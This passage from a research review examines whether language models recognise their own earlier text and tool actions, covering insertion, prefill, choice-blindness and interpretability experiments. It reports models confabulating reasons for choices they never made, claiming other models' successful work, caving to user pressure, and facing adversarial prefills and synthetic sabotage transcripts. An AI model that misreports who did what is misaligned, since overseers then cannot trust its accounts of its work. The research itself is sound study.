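One reason is that the ratings depended mainly on which model was answering. Llama 4 never gave the highest rating in 12,000 answers, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the lowest only three times. When a model rates nearly all its answers the same, its ratings can't be used to tell which ones to trust. Llama 3.3 had a different problem after feedback on the shorter lists. Its accuracy improved, but a wrong answer picked at random now had a higher rating than a correct one about two times in three. This happened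 because its confidence differed between its own words and supplied words in general. Among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better than it had without feedback. So an agent's confidence that it performed some action could be misleading even if the agent is usually right about what it did.

### Accepting a choice one did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people and models for choice blindness. To study the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots, he had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses and pick the better one. For four of the pairs, he showed participants the response they had rejected on the next page, under a heading that labelled it as their selection, and asked why they had chosen it.

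The participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, slightly more than in the original experiment with photographs, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a response about how the planet Venus came to be linked with the devil. The participant was then shown the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

People who miss a swap may still remember their choice. Wu had language models sort the explanations by content, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped response, while 34.5% drew on the response the participant had chosen, even though the participant had not objected to the swap. Another 35.5% were too vague to assign to either. Some participants apparently remembered something of their choice but either did not notice that the page contradicted it or noticed and said nothing.

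Wu then ran a version of the same test on fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. In the next message, the experimenter misstated the choice, for example by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B, and asked the model to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

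When a model accepts a false account of its choice, its explanation can resemble the ones people give. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false accounts, but in one clear case of confabulated agency, it first dismissed Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive" and then, when told that it had preferred A, called it "focused, clear, and relevant".

The original choice and the reasons for it were still in the transcript, so a model could catch the false account by looking them up. To make this harder, Wu had the models answer the first message with only a letter. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false account, and one did better without the reasons than with them.

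Wu concludes that some models only compare the user's claim with the reasons they wrote, while others check their earlier choice. That may be right, but DeepSeek-R1's own letter was still in the transcript when it accepted the opposite one. It may have failed to check, or it may have checked and agreed with the user anyway because it had no stated reasons to defend. Asking "Which response did you choose?" before asking for an explanation would help distinguish these possibilities. The models also accepted false accounts more often when they had picked the response that human raters had rejected, which Wu takes as a sign of a weak preference.

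The condition without reasons most closely resembles the situation of an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning. A question such as "Why did you change line 40?" presupposes that the agent made the change, much as Wu's false accounts did. Agent C might therefore accept the premise and explain A's edit.

Accepting a false account of a past choice is a different mistake from giving in to pressure. Wu tested pressure separately by correctly describing the model's choice, then telling it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of cases. Since the description was accurate, these switches were not memory errors. The figure covers thirteen models because a programming error had combined pressure with a false account for the other two.

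A clearer record of who did what could improve an agent's reports by helping it reject a false account, but it would do little for an agent that knows the facts and abandons them when the user insists. When an owner keeps repeating "But you ran those tests!", the agent faces both problems, and Wu's results don't cleanly measure that combination.

### Whether models read the label

Looking up a source only helps if the model uses the record. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 open models do so, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers placed the same neutral description under the assistant, user or system label and asked each model who had written it. None of the models had written the text, so its style could not reveal the answer, and the correct answer depended only on the label.

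Only seven models met the low threshold for passing, which was to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant's message than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B, which passed, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's message and at most 0.07 for the rest. The setting was slightly artificial because the message in question opened the conversation, whereas an assistant normally speaks second. But when the message followed a user's request, only five of the 17 models tested that way passed.

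Qwen3.8-27B also relied on a cue other than the assistant label, the empty reasoning block that its format adds to earlier assistant messages. When the researchers left out that block but kept the label, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The model did better when it could reason before answering, identifying 63% of these messages as its own. At least one current model therefore uses traces of reasoning as a clue to authorship, and an agent built on it might fail to recognize its own earlier turns if software strips those traces out.

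### Recognising one's own text

When the label is missing or wrong, a model has to recognize its own text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that further training could make them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts that same year and found no consistent ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts that the models in the Davidson study picked the answer they considered best.

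Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, were similarly sceptical after testing ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right about 10–11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Asked to answer yes or no to whether they had written a text themselves, most models scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no". That comparison is too harsh, since always answering "no" gives a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Some models may also have answered "no" out of caution. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim authorship without being certain.

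*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an easier task, in which a model has to tell its own continuation of a passage from a human one. Guessing gives 50%, and three people in a pilot got everything right. Of the 18 models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15 abilities in the benchmark, so it did better than guessing on this one. On most of the abilities, the average model got 22% to 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which for a choice between two texts would mean 61% to 73% correct. Even a high score would not prove that a model recognized its own writing, because it could succeed by spotting which text came from a machine.

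In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and almost zero for human text. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its own base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant. The probability fell to 0.05 for summaries that Llama itself had written in the character of a pirate. These results suggest that the model was judging whether its usual assistant character could have written the text.

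If agent C judged its actions this way, it might claim A's edit and also disown an edit of its own that followed the unfamiliar conventions of someone else's project. None of these experiments covered tool actions, which, unlike words and preferences, leave evidence outside the conversation. C can open dates.py and confirm that the bug is gone, but the corrected line will look the same whether A or C wrote it.

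## Experiments that replace part of a model's own history

Wang and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether agents recognise their own actions. They took opinions, and in some experiments long series of tool actions, that a model had not produced and placed them under its assistant label. They then asked the model whose work it was.

### Inserted opinions on trivial matters

This kind of test is hard to interpret when the inserted text is harmful, because a model may reject a plan to seize power in one of its earlier turns without knowing who wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore began with trivial choices, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. Each model answered seven rephrasings of every question, and the researchers kept only those questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had such stable preferences on 652 of 1,527 questions.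 Eight models accepted insertions and had enough stable preferences for the test: three Claude 4.5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models.

The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejected, such as satin sheets. The text was unfinished reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier turn. Outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so for these models the researchers put the reasoning in a visible block marked as thinking. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, the user then asked for one final answer.

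In the main version of the test, the model had written the inserted text in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which option to argue for. The text therefore came from the same model but a different run, much like the turns that agent C inherits from agent A.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether any of the model's earlier content had been inserted, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about its own text. It detected about 35% of the inserted reasoning and about 35% of the inserted openings, but only 9% of the inserted earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the openings, but wrongly answered "not me" for up to 4% of its untouched answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, while the other four models almost always answered "me".

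### Saying "not me" and changing course

A model can also react to an insertion without calling it foreign, by drifting back to its usual answer. Wang and colleagues call this resistance and measured it separately, using GPT-5 to judge which answer each response ended up giving.

One of their examples shows how much the two reactions can differ. Opus 4.5 normally prefers a private nook to an open-plan workspace. After an inserted turn in favour of open-plan offices, it chose the nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." It resisted successfully by one measure, since it returned to its usual preference, but it also confabulated agency by taking the inserted turn for its own and supplying a motive for it. The turn was actually there because the researchers had asked for it.

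The two reactions came apart in roughly a third of Opus 4.5's trials or more:

| Place of the insertion | Said "not me" but followed the insertion | Said "me" but returned to its usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models that detected more therefore did not generally resist more. But this correlation is based on averages, so we can't tell from it whether detection and resistance go together within one model. They did to some extent when the inserted text was reasoning. The rounded figures imply that Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in about two-thirds of the trials where it said "not me" and in about 40% of the others.

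Noticing the insertion may have helped Opus 4.5 to resist it, but the influence may also have run the other way, because the question about authorship came last. A model that had already changed course could treat the resulting contradiction in its transcript as a clue. In one case Opus 4.5 pointed out that the reasoning favoured saltwater while the answer said freshwater, and concluded that somebody had tampered with the text.

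The style of the insertions affected detection much more than resistance. Wang and colleagues had other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, rewrite the insertions in their own words while keeping the argument. This multiplied the odds of saying "not me" by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%, and by 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. The rewriting had almost no effect on whether models returned to their usual answers. That depended on which option the insertion favoured, partly by construction, because a model has nothing to resist when the insertion favours its usual answer.

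Research on human memory suggested that C would mistake A's work for its own more often than it would B's, because C and A run on the same model. The rewriting experiment comes close to testing this, since it changed only the writer and kept the label, the question and the argument the same. As predicted, the three Claude models detected rewritten insertions more often than those in their own words, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

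A second set of questions covered ethics and topics such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning on 87% of these, compared with 49% for the trivial choices, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67% to 53%. Resisting the reasoning therefore did not necessarily mean recognising it as inserted. When the model objected openly, it usually blamed the question or itself. For example, after an inserted turn condemned waking a child for school, it reversed the verdict and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

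### What better questions brought out

When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason first instead of answering immediately, its balanced accuracy at detecting inserted reasoning rose to 96%. Its accuracy on complete earlier turns had been close to chance, but it reached about 70% when the model could reason or when the question listed signs of foreign text, such as an unfamiliar voice. Accuracy fell in every condition when the question didn't mention insertion and asked only whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns.

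A warning at the start of the conversation also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. But it made Opus 4.5 back away more often from answers that nobody had tampered with. When the earlier turns were untouched, the share of trials counted as resistance rose from 1% to 12%.

Wang and colleagues sorted the reasons that Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 detections. For inserted openings, it mostly cited a voice unlike its own, and for earlier turns it cited the voice or a contradiction with its final answer. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd format, mainly the visible thinking block, which Opus 4.5 rarely writes in reply to a casual question. The experiment seems to have created this clue, but the clue can't fully explain the detections, because the untouched answers that Wang and colleagues print for this condition contain the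 same kind of block. Reasons given after the fact are also weak evidence of what drove a judgement, both for models and for the shoppers Nisbett and Wilson studied.

Changing the text is a better way to find out what a model relies on. In one experiment, each model was given five of its own natural answers to imitate while it wrote the insertions. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. So the two models had mostly been detecting the stilted style of text written to order.

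At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues had the insertions rewritten in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 then rejected 93% of them as not its own, and Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly all. DeepSeek V3 accepted almost all of about 2,000 pirate insertions as its own. When the insertions were in a cute internet baby talk, DeepSeek V3 rejected 7.5%, and Gemma 3 27B, which had appeared unable to detect insertions in the main test, rejected 96%. Some models that score at chance may need a larger difference in style before they reject an insertion.

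### Software tasks and ordinary chats

The preference test involved a few sentences of opinion. To get closer to the work of agents, Wang and colleagues had six models produce complete transcripts in three settings. In one, the models fixed bugs in real software projects from the SWE-bench benchmark, which requires many tool calls. In the other two, another model played the user and either asked for help with everyday matters or gave the model harmless tasks to do with tools. They then loaded each transcript into the model that had produced it or into a different one, and asked that model who had written the assistant's turns.

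They asked in four ways. The basic question asked whether the model had generated the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. Another left out any mention of insertion, a third invited the model to reason, and the last explained how insertion works and listed signs to look for. The table shows balanced accuracy for three of the six models, where guessing gives 50%:

| Transcripts | Model | Basic question | No mention of insertion | With reasoning | Detailed explanation |
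|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Software tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Software tasks | GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Everyday chats | Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 52% |
| Everyday chats | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| Everyday chats | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 54% | 66% | 73% |
| Other tool tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 64% | 73% |
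| Other tool tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 46% | 75% | 63% |
| Other tool tasks | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 50% | 64% | 78% |

When asked the basic question, Opus 4.5 separated its own software work from that of others well but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Opus 4.5's result also depended on the wording. Its accuracy on the software tasks fell to 52% when the prompt invited it to reason, although the same invitation had greatly helped in the preference test. A general ability to recognize its own work should not vary this much with the task and wording. The models more likely relied on differences specific to each setting, such as the format of tool calls, the length of the transcript or the habits of a particular writer.

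These scores leave out the hardest comparison, because Wang and colleagues excluded transcripts by other Claude models when they tested a Claude model. They did this so as not to penalise it for confusing near-identical sources. The 80% therefore describes how well Opus 4.5 told its work from that of GPT and Gemini models, whereas agent C would have to tell its edits from those of agent A, which runs on the same model.

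GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded. In one case, Gemini read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix with a test. Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias might explain why GPT-5.2 scored below 50% on software tasks when asked two of the questions, since a model that claims other models' successes and disowns its own failures will do worse than chance.

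Such an agent would be especially misleading when a team wants to know what went wrong, because it would take credit for others' good work and deny its own bad work. A more innocent explanation is that a capable model has some reason to expect its own attempts to succeed. In this test, though, the other models were often capable too, so success was weak evidence of who had done the work.

Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the opposite direction. It answered "not me" to almost every software transcript, including most of those in which it had succeeded. Its answers must have depended on the wording of the question, though, because its balanced accuracy with the detailed explanation was 86%, which is possible only if it accepted at least 72% of its own transcripts there.

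This makes another of Wang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They gave models 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing serious harm, such as sabotaging research, and Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of them. The answer was correct, but a model that disowned everything would have scored 100%. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own actions. Opus 4.5 may have recognised that it had not written the text, or it may have refused to identify with the behaviour.

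Hidden formatting caused a different problem. Inspect, the evaluation software the researchers used, saved GPT-5.2's turns with an identification code. When Inspect reloaded the transcripts for another model, it sometimes added the code to the text inside a tag. The tags didn't appear in Inspect's viewer, so the researchers could see them only in the raw requests. Opus 4.5 received them as ordinary text and sometimes cited them as proof that it had not written the turn. On about 100 chats, its attribution rate differed by 24 percentage points with and without the tags. On 47 software transcripts, the difference was 8.5 points in the other direction, but that is only four answers.

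The tags were a flaw in the measurement. In a real handoff, an agent could use similar leftover text to identify the turns it inherited, but relying on this would be unwise because the next version of the software may remove that text.

### The same conversations for every model

Models are difficult to compare on transcripts they produced themselves, because the transcripts differ in so many ways. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which 14 models read versions of the same 198 conversations, taken from two public collections. In most versions, the researchers replaced one assistant turn with text from another source, usually one of six older models. The tested model rated from 0 to 100 how likely this turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

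The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen original one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the replaced turn higher scores 1. Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76, Opus 4.5 at 0.75 and GPT-5.2 at 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, so both tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements.

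None of the tested models had written the original turns, so the test measures how well a model notices a turn that doesn't match the rest of a conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing. A careful human reader could also notice such a mismatch. In one example, an assistant that had been writing short, casual replies produced a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability that the list came from a different source at 85%, while GPT-4o-mini, which had written the list, put it at 10%. Perhaps the older GPT models scored below 0.5 because polished AI prose looked normal to them and the casual replies around it looked strange.

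The models seldom mentioned these mismatches when nobody asked about them. Wang and colleagues also had each model continue the conversations, which produced 38,808 continuations. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and all of those that did came from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Even obvious mismatches could go unmentioned. In a conversation about somebody who denied the Holocaust, the researchers replaced one turn with an unrelated passage about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of a foreign source at 100% when asked, but when told to continue the conversation, it offered sympathy and advice and didn't mention the software.

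That behaviour is reasonable in a conversation, where the user wants help, not commentary on the transcript. But an owner who relies on agents to flag problems cannot take an agent's silence as a sign that it regards everything under its label as its own.

### Whether the model meant it

Another way to test ownership is to ask a model whether it meant to say something, instead of whether it said it. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, inserted text at the start of ten open models' answers that led them to comply with harmful requests. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", a question taken from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. When the inserted text had changed whether the response was safe, the models said they had intended just over a quarter of the responses on average.

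The rate was that low in large part because the models were generally ready to call responses accidents, whether or not something was wrong. They claimed only about half of the responses that nobody had interfered with. They also tended to judge a response by its content rather than its origin, and about half of the Llama models' denials appealed to policy or ethical guidelines.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked the same models whether anyone had tampered with their responses. Three of the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not anyone had. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had distinguished tampered from untampered responses better than any other model when asked about intention. A person who had noticed interference would probably give compatible answers to both questions.

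### Hidden ability or surface clues

These results have two possible explanations. Some models may be able to tell their own text from other text, but show it only when asked in the right way. Or they may call any unusual text foreign, whoever wrote it. Four of Wang's co-authors leaned towards the second explanation in an earlier account. *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rare in normal conversation.

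Most of the evidence for a hidden ability comes from the Claude models. Opus 4.5 detected nearly all of the inserted reasoning when it could think first. It also disowned some text that it had written itself in another conversation, so it wasn't only recognising the styles of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* adds evidence that some Claude models consult their earlier intentions, rather than only reacting to odd phrasing, when they judge whether an output was theirs.

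However, the clues that changed the models' answers often had nothing to do with authorship. Two of them were the success of a bug fix and a tag that the software added by mistake, and neither shows who fixed the bug. The imitation experiment is even stronger evidence against a robust ability, because detection almost disappeared even though the inserted text still came from outside the run.

A separate experiment on reasoning supports the same conclusion. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They left half of the models' reasoning passages intact and altered the rest, for example by deleting the second half or substituting another model's reasoning on the same problem. Even when warned that changes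 were possible, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at noticing them. In early trials without the warning, they were no better than chance.

The experiment also compared how well models noticed changes to their own reasoning and to another model's. If models had special knowledge of their own reasoning, they should notice changes to it more easily, but Napa and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the four models. When told that someone had added an irrelevant step, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on the general knowledge questions, but they found a paraphrased or missing step only a few per cent of the time.

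The surface reading therefore explains more of the evidence. But any model that recognises inserted text has to do so from some feature of the text, since identical text leaves a model in an identical state. One such feature, a difference from what the model would have written, is a legitimate clue to authorship, unlike a stray tag, and the Claude models evidently use it. This clue is weakest in an ordinary handoff between two agents on the same model. When A writes naturally and C takes over, C receives text much like the imitated insertions, of which Opus 4.5 detected at most 6%. Nobody deliberately makes A's work look foreign to C, though a long series of tool actions may offer more clues than a few sentences about sheets.

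All the models in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, are older than today's best. Newer models may do better, as Napa and colleagues note, but outside researchers are limited in how they can check. They can test current Claude models only with complete earlier turns. Opus 4.5 had its lowest detection rate in the preference test on such turns.

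## Measurements inside models

Whether a model answers "me" or "not me" depends heavily on how researchers phrase the question. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also directly measure how it processes its own text and other text. They have found differences, but these mostly reflect how familiar or expected the text is, and text can be familiar to a model that didn't write it in the current run.

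### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "passed" and "failed", with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The entropy is then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is called a nat. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives "passed" 99% and "failed" 1%, the entropy is only 0.06. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the sum has many more terms, but it works the same way.

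G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models (base models trained further as assistants) have three to four times lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. On its own chat answers, Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats, equivalent to choosing between two tokens when one has a probability of 99.7%. On ordinary web text, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. This contrast exaggerates the effect of authorship, because the web text also had no role labels and was a different kind of writing.

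A better-controlled test used answers by five models to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama processed each answer under the assistant label, under the user label and without a label. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats. The gap between its own answers and the others was widest under the assistant label, so both the text and the label affected the gap. The base version of Llama showed almost no gap on the same answers.

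Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict than the others.

The effect also grows with model size. G. and Lindsey compared two or three models at each of four sizes and found no gap at about 2 billion parameters and a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. They did not test today's best models, so it is unknown whether the trend continues.

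The researchers traced when the gap appears in training using OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model available in versions from successive training stages. The base version showed essentially no gap. The next version, trained to imitate example answers, had lower entropy on its own text, but only under the assistant label. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to the user label and to unlabeled text. A final stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, widened the gap further.

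OLMo-3 was trained on text from other sources in the first two stages after the base model, so it developed the gap before any training on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that this training makes a model more confident whenever it writes as the assistant, and that its own text then contains fewer surprises, which makes it even more confident.

### How surprise lowers or raises entropy

The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the example above, the 99% token has a surprise of 0.01 and the 1% token a surprise of 4.6. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them.

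G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added one token from a chosen rank in the model's predictions, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(change in entropy) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

S is the surprise of the added token and H is the entropy before it. A token more surprising than expected leaves the model less certain about what comes next. The strength of this effect, a, was similar for chats and web text and for the base model. The constant b was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The chat measurements all came from the start of an answer, where almost any first word removes much of the uncertainty about what follows, so b may partly reflect the token's position.

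Next, the researchers tested whether an internal signal of surprise causes these changes. They grouped the model's internal states by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. Entropy rose when they pushed the model's activity towards the high-surprise averages and fell when they pushed it towards the low-surprise ones. They also found internal states that tracked entropy, but pushing on those changed the actual entropy by at most 0.06 nats across a range of 0.93. Information that researchers can read from a model's activity may therefore have little influence on what the model does.

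The surprise signal partly explains the own-text effect. A model mostly writes tokens it considers likely, so its own text contains few surprises, and a run of unsurprising tokens lowers entropy. Even the base model's entropy drifted down as it wrote, provided the software sampled mainly the likelier tokens. This mechanism does not record who wrote the text. Memorised passages also produce very low entropy, and a routine command to run tests probably does too, whoever typed it.

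One finding is harder to explain by predictability alone. G. and Lindsey had a model read conversations in the same format, containing either its own turns or turns by Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The internal directions that tracked entropy and surprise were almost unrelated in the two cases, so the model evidently processed the two kinds of text differently. But a model that small writes noticeably different answers from a large one, and the experiment can't distinguish the effect of that difference from the effect of authorship. A comparison with text from a closely related model would be more informative.

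### When style and label disagree

Entropy mainly concerns which model wrote a text. A second kind of measurement concerns which role a model perceives the text as coming from, and whether it relies on the label or on how the text sounds.

In real conversations, a text's role label nearly always matches its style, since text under the user label usually sounds like a user. A classifier trained on conversations could therefore learn to detect either one. Ye and colleagues trained theirs on identical text under every label, so it could learn only the trace that the label itself leaves inside the model. This "role probe" gives each token a probability for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.

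In the gardening conversation, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels and 83% without labels. Under the user label, it still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Text from other roles showed a similar pattern. In three of the models that Ye and colleagues tested on a larger scale, text that sounded like a user's but had the tool label scored 79% to 88% as user text and at most 18% as tool output.

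A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, as with the entropy signal. Here, the probes' scores predicted how models behaved in other experiments by the same researchers, which is some reason to think the models do use this information.

These results cast doubt on whether a logfile handoff keeps agents' work apart. The new agent receives its predecessor's responses as tool output, which looks clear to anyone reading the transcript. But the responses still sound like an assistant's, and if style outweighs the label there too, the new agent may process them much as it would its own earlier turns. This is a prediction, since Ye and colleagues didn't test such logs.

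More basically, role probes don't test whether a model can tell apart agents that share a role. Agents A, B and C all write as assistants, so a model could identify every speaker's role correctly and still not know which of the three edited dates.py.

### How a model decides that its answer was tampered with

G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B processes its own text differently from other text but does not use that difference when asked about authorship.

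The researchers began with open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 answers to each of eight such requests, the post-trained model chose from a much narrower range of topics than the base model, which suggests that it largely settles on a topic before it writes anything. The researchers then started some of the post-trained model's answers with an opening like "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the user had asked about haggis.

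In a further test, the researchers told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer the request, examine its answer and judge whether this had happened. They then edited the key-value cache, replacing the stored results for the user's request but not those for the answer.

In one version, the model freely chose a food and correctly reported that nobody had interfered. The researchers then swapped in the stored results from a request to describe haggis. The model's answer no longer matched its stored state, and it reported an insertion that had never happened. The swap could produce this false report for all eight topics, but only when made at the right moment.

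The researchers also produced the reverse effect by swapping in a request that matched the inserted text. On five topics where the model reliably noticed inserted openings, it had given "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, that probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

These swaps could change the verdict even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine it. So the model apparently judges authorship when asked, by comparing the answer with the plan in its cache, rather than deciding while writing and remembering the result.

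The comparison doesn't depend on the surprise signal. G. and Lindsey split the effect of a swap into a part along the internal directions for entropy and surprise, and a remainder. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. This could help explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between detecting an insertion and resisting it. A model might drift back towards its usual answer because the inserted text is surprising, without making the comparison that would lead it to say "not me".

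The reasons Llama gave for its verdicts are also doubtful. In one example, about a colour, it called an opening "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Its instructions were to look for unnatural phrasing and changes of style, so this was an obvious reason to give. But the cache experiment shows that a mismatch in topic can decide the verdict even when the wording stays the same.

### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

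Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an earlier, related experiment on Claude models. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident, and the model typically called it an accident.

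Lindsey then repeated the test with one change. He had recorded the model's internal activity when somebody asked it about bread and subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words, which left a pattern specific to bread. He added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example the explanation was so odd that the model backed away from it, but in another example the explanation was plausible and the model stated it confidently.

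The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words and included two controls. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word to check that the model wasn't just reacting to any disturbance. In others, he added the right pattern only after the reply, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect, so the result depended on the model's state before the reply.

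Lindsey tested nine production models, and the two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, showed the effect most strongly. All nine are now old, and he stresses that such abilities were highly unreliable even in the best of them.

Lindsey interprets the result as evidence that the model uses its earlier intention, meaning a stored prediction of what it was about to say. A model could also work out afresh what it would have said, without using that prediction. He describes these as the two ends of a range, and the experiment doesn't fully separate them. The added pattern changed the model's stored states for the sentence, so a fresh calculation from those states could also have produced "bread".

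Lindsey chose the word in both versions, so the model's first answer was correct, and adding the pattern made its second answer wrong. If an agent judges its past actions in this way, it will accept any action that matches its stored expectations, even one it never performed.

### Direct access or inference

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that models have direct access to their internal states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with equal or less computation. In the paper's experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software draws the next token. The models appeared to introspect by a looser definition but did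 not meet this one.

The same test works for authorship. Suppose agent C says it did not write a turn. If another model reading the same transcript would judge just as well, C has inferred the answer from evidence available to anyone. The experiment by Napa and colleagues on altered reasoning came close to this test and found no significant advantage for a model's own reasoning over another model's.

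In a companion to the "bread" experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) challenges this experiment.

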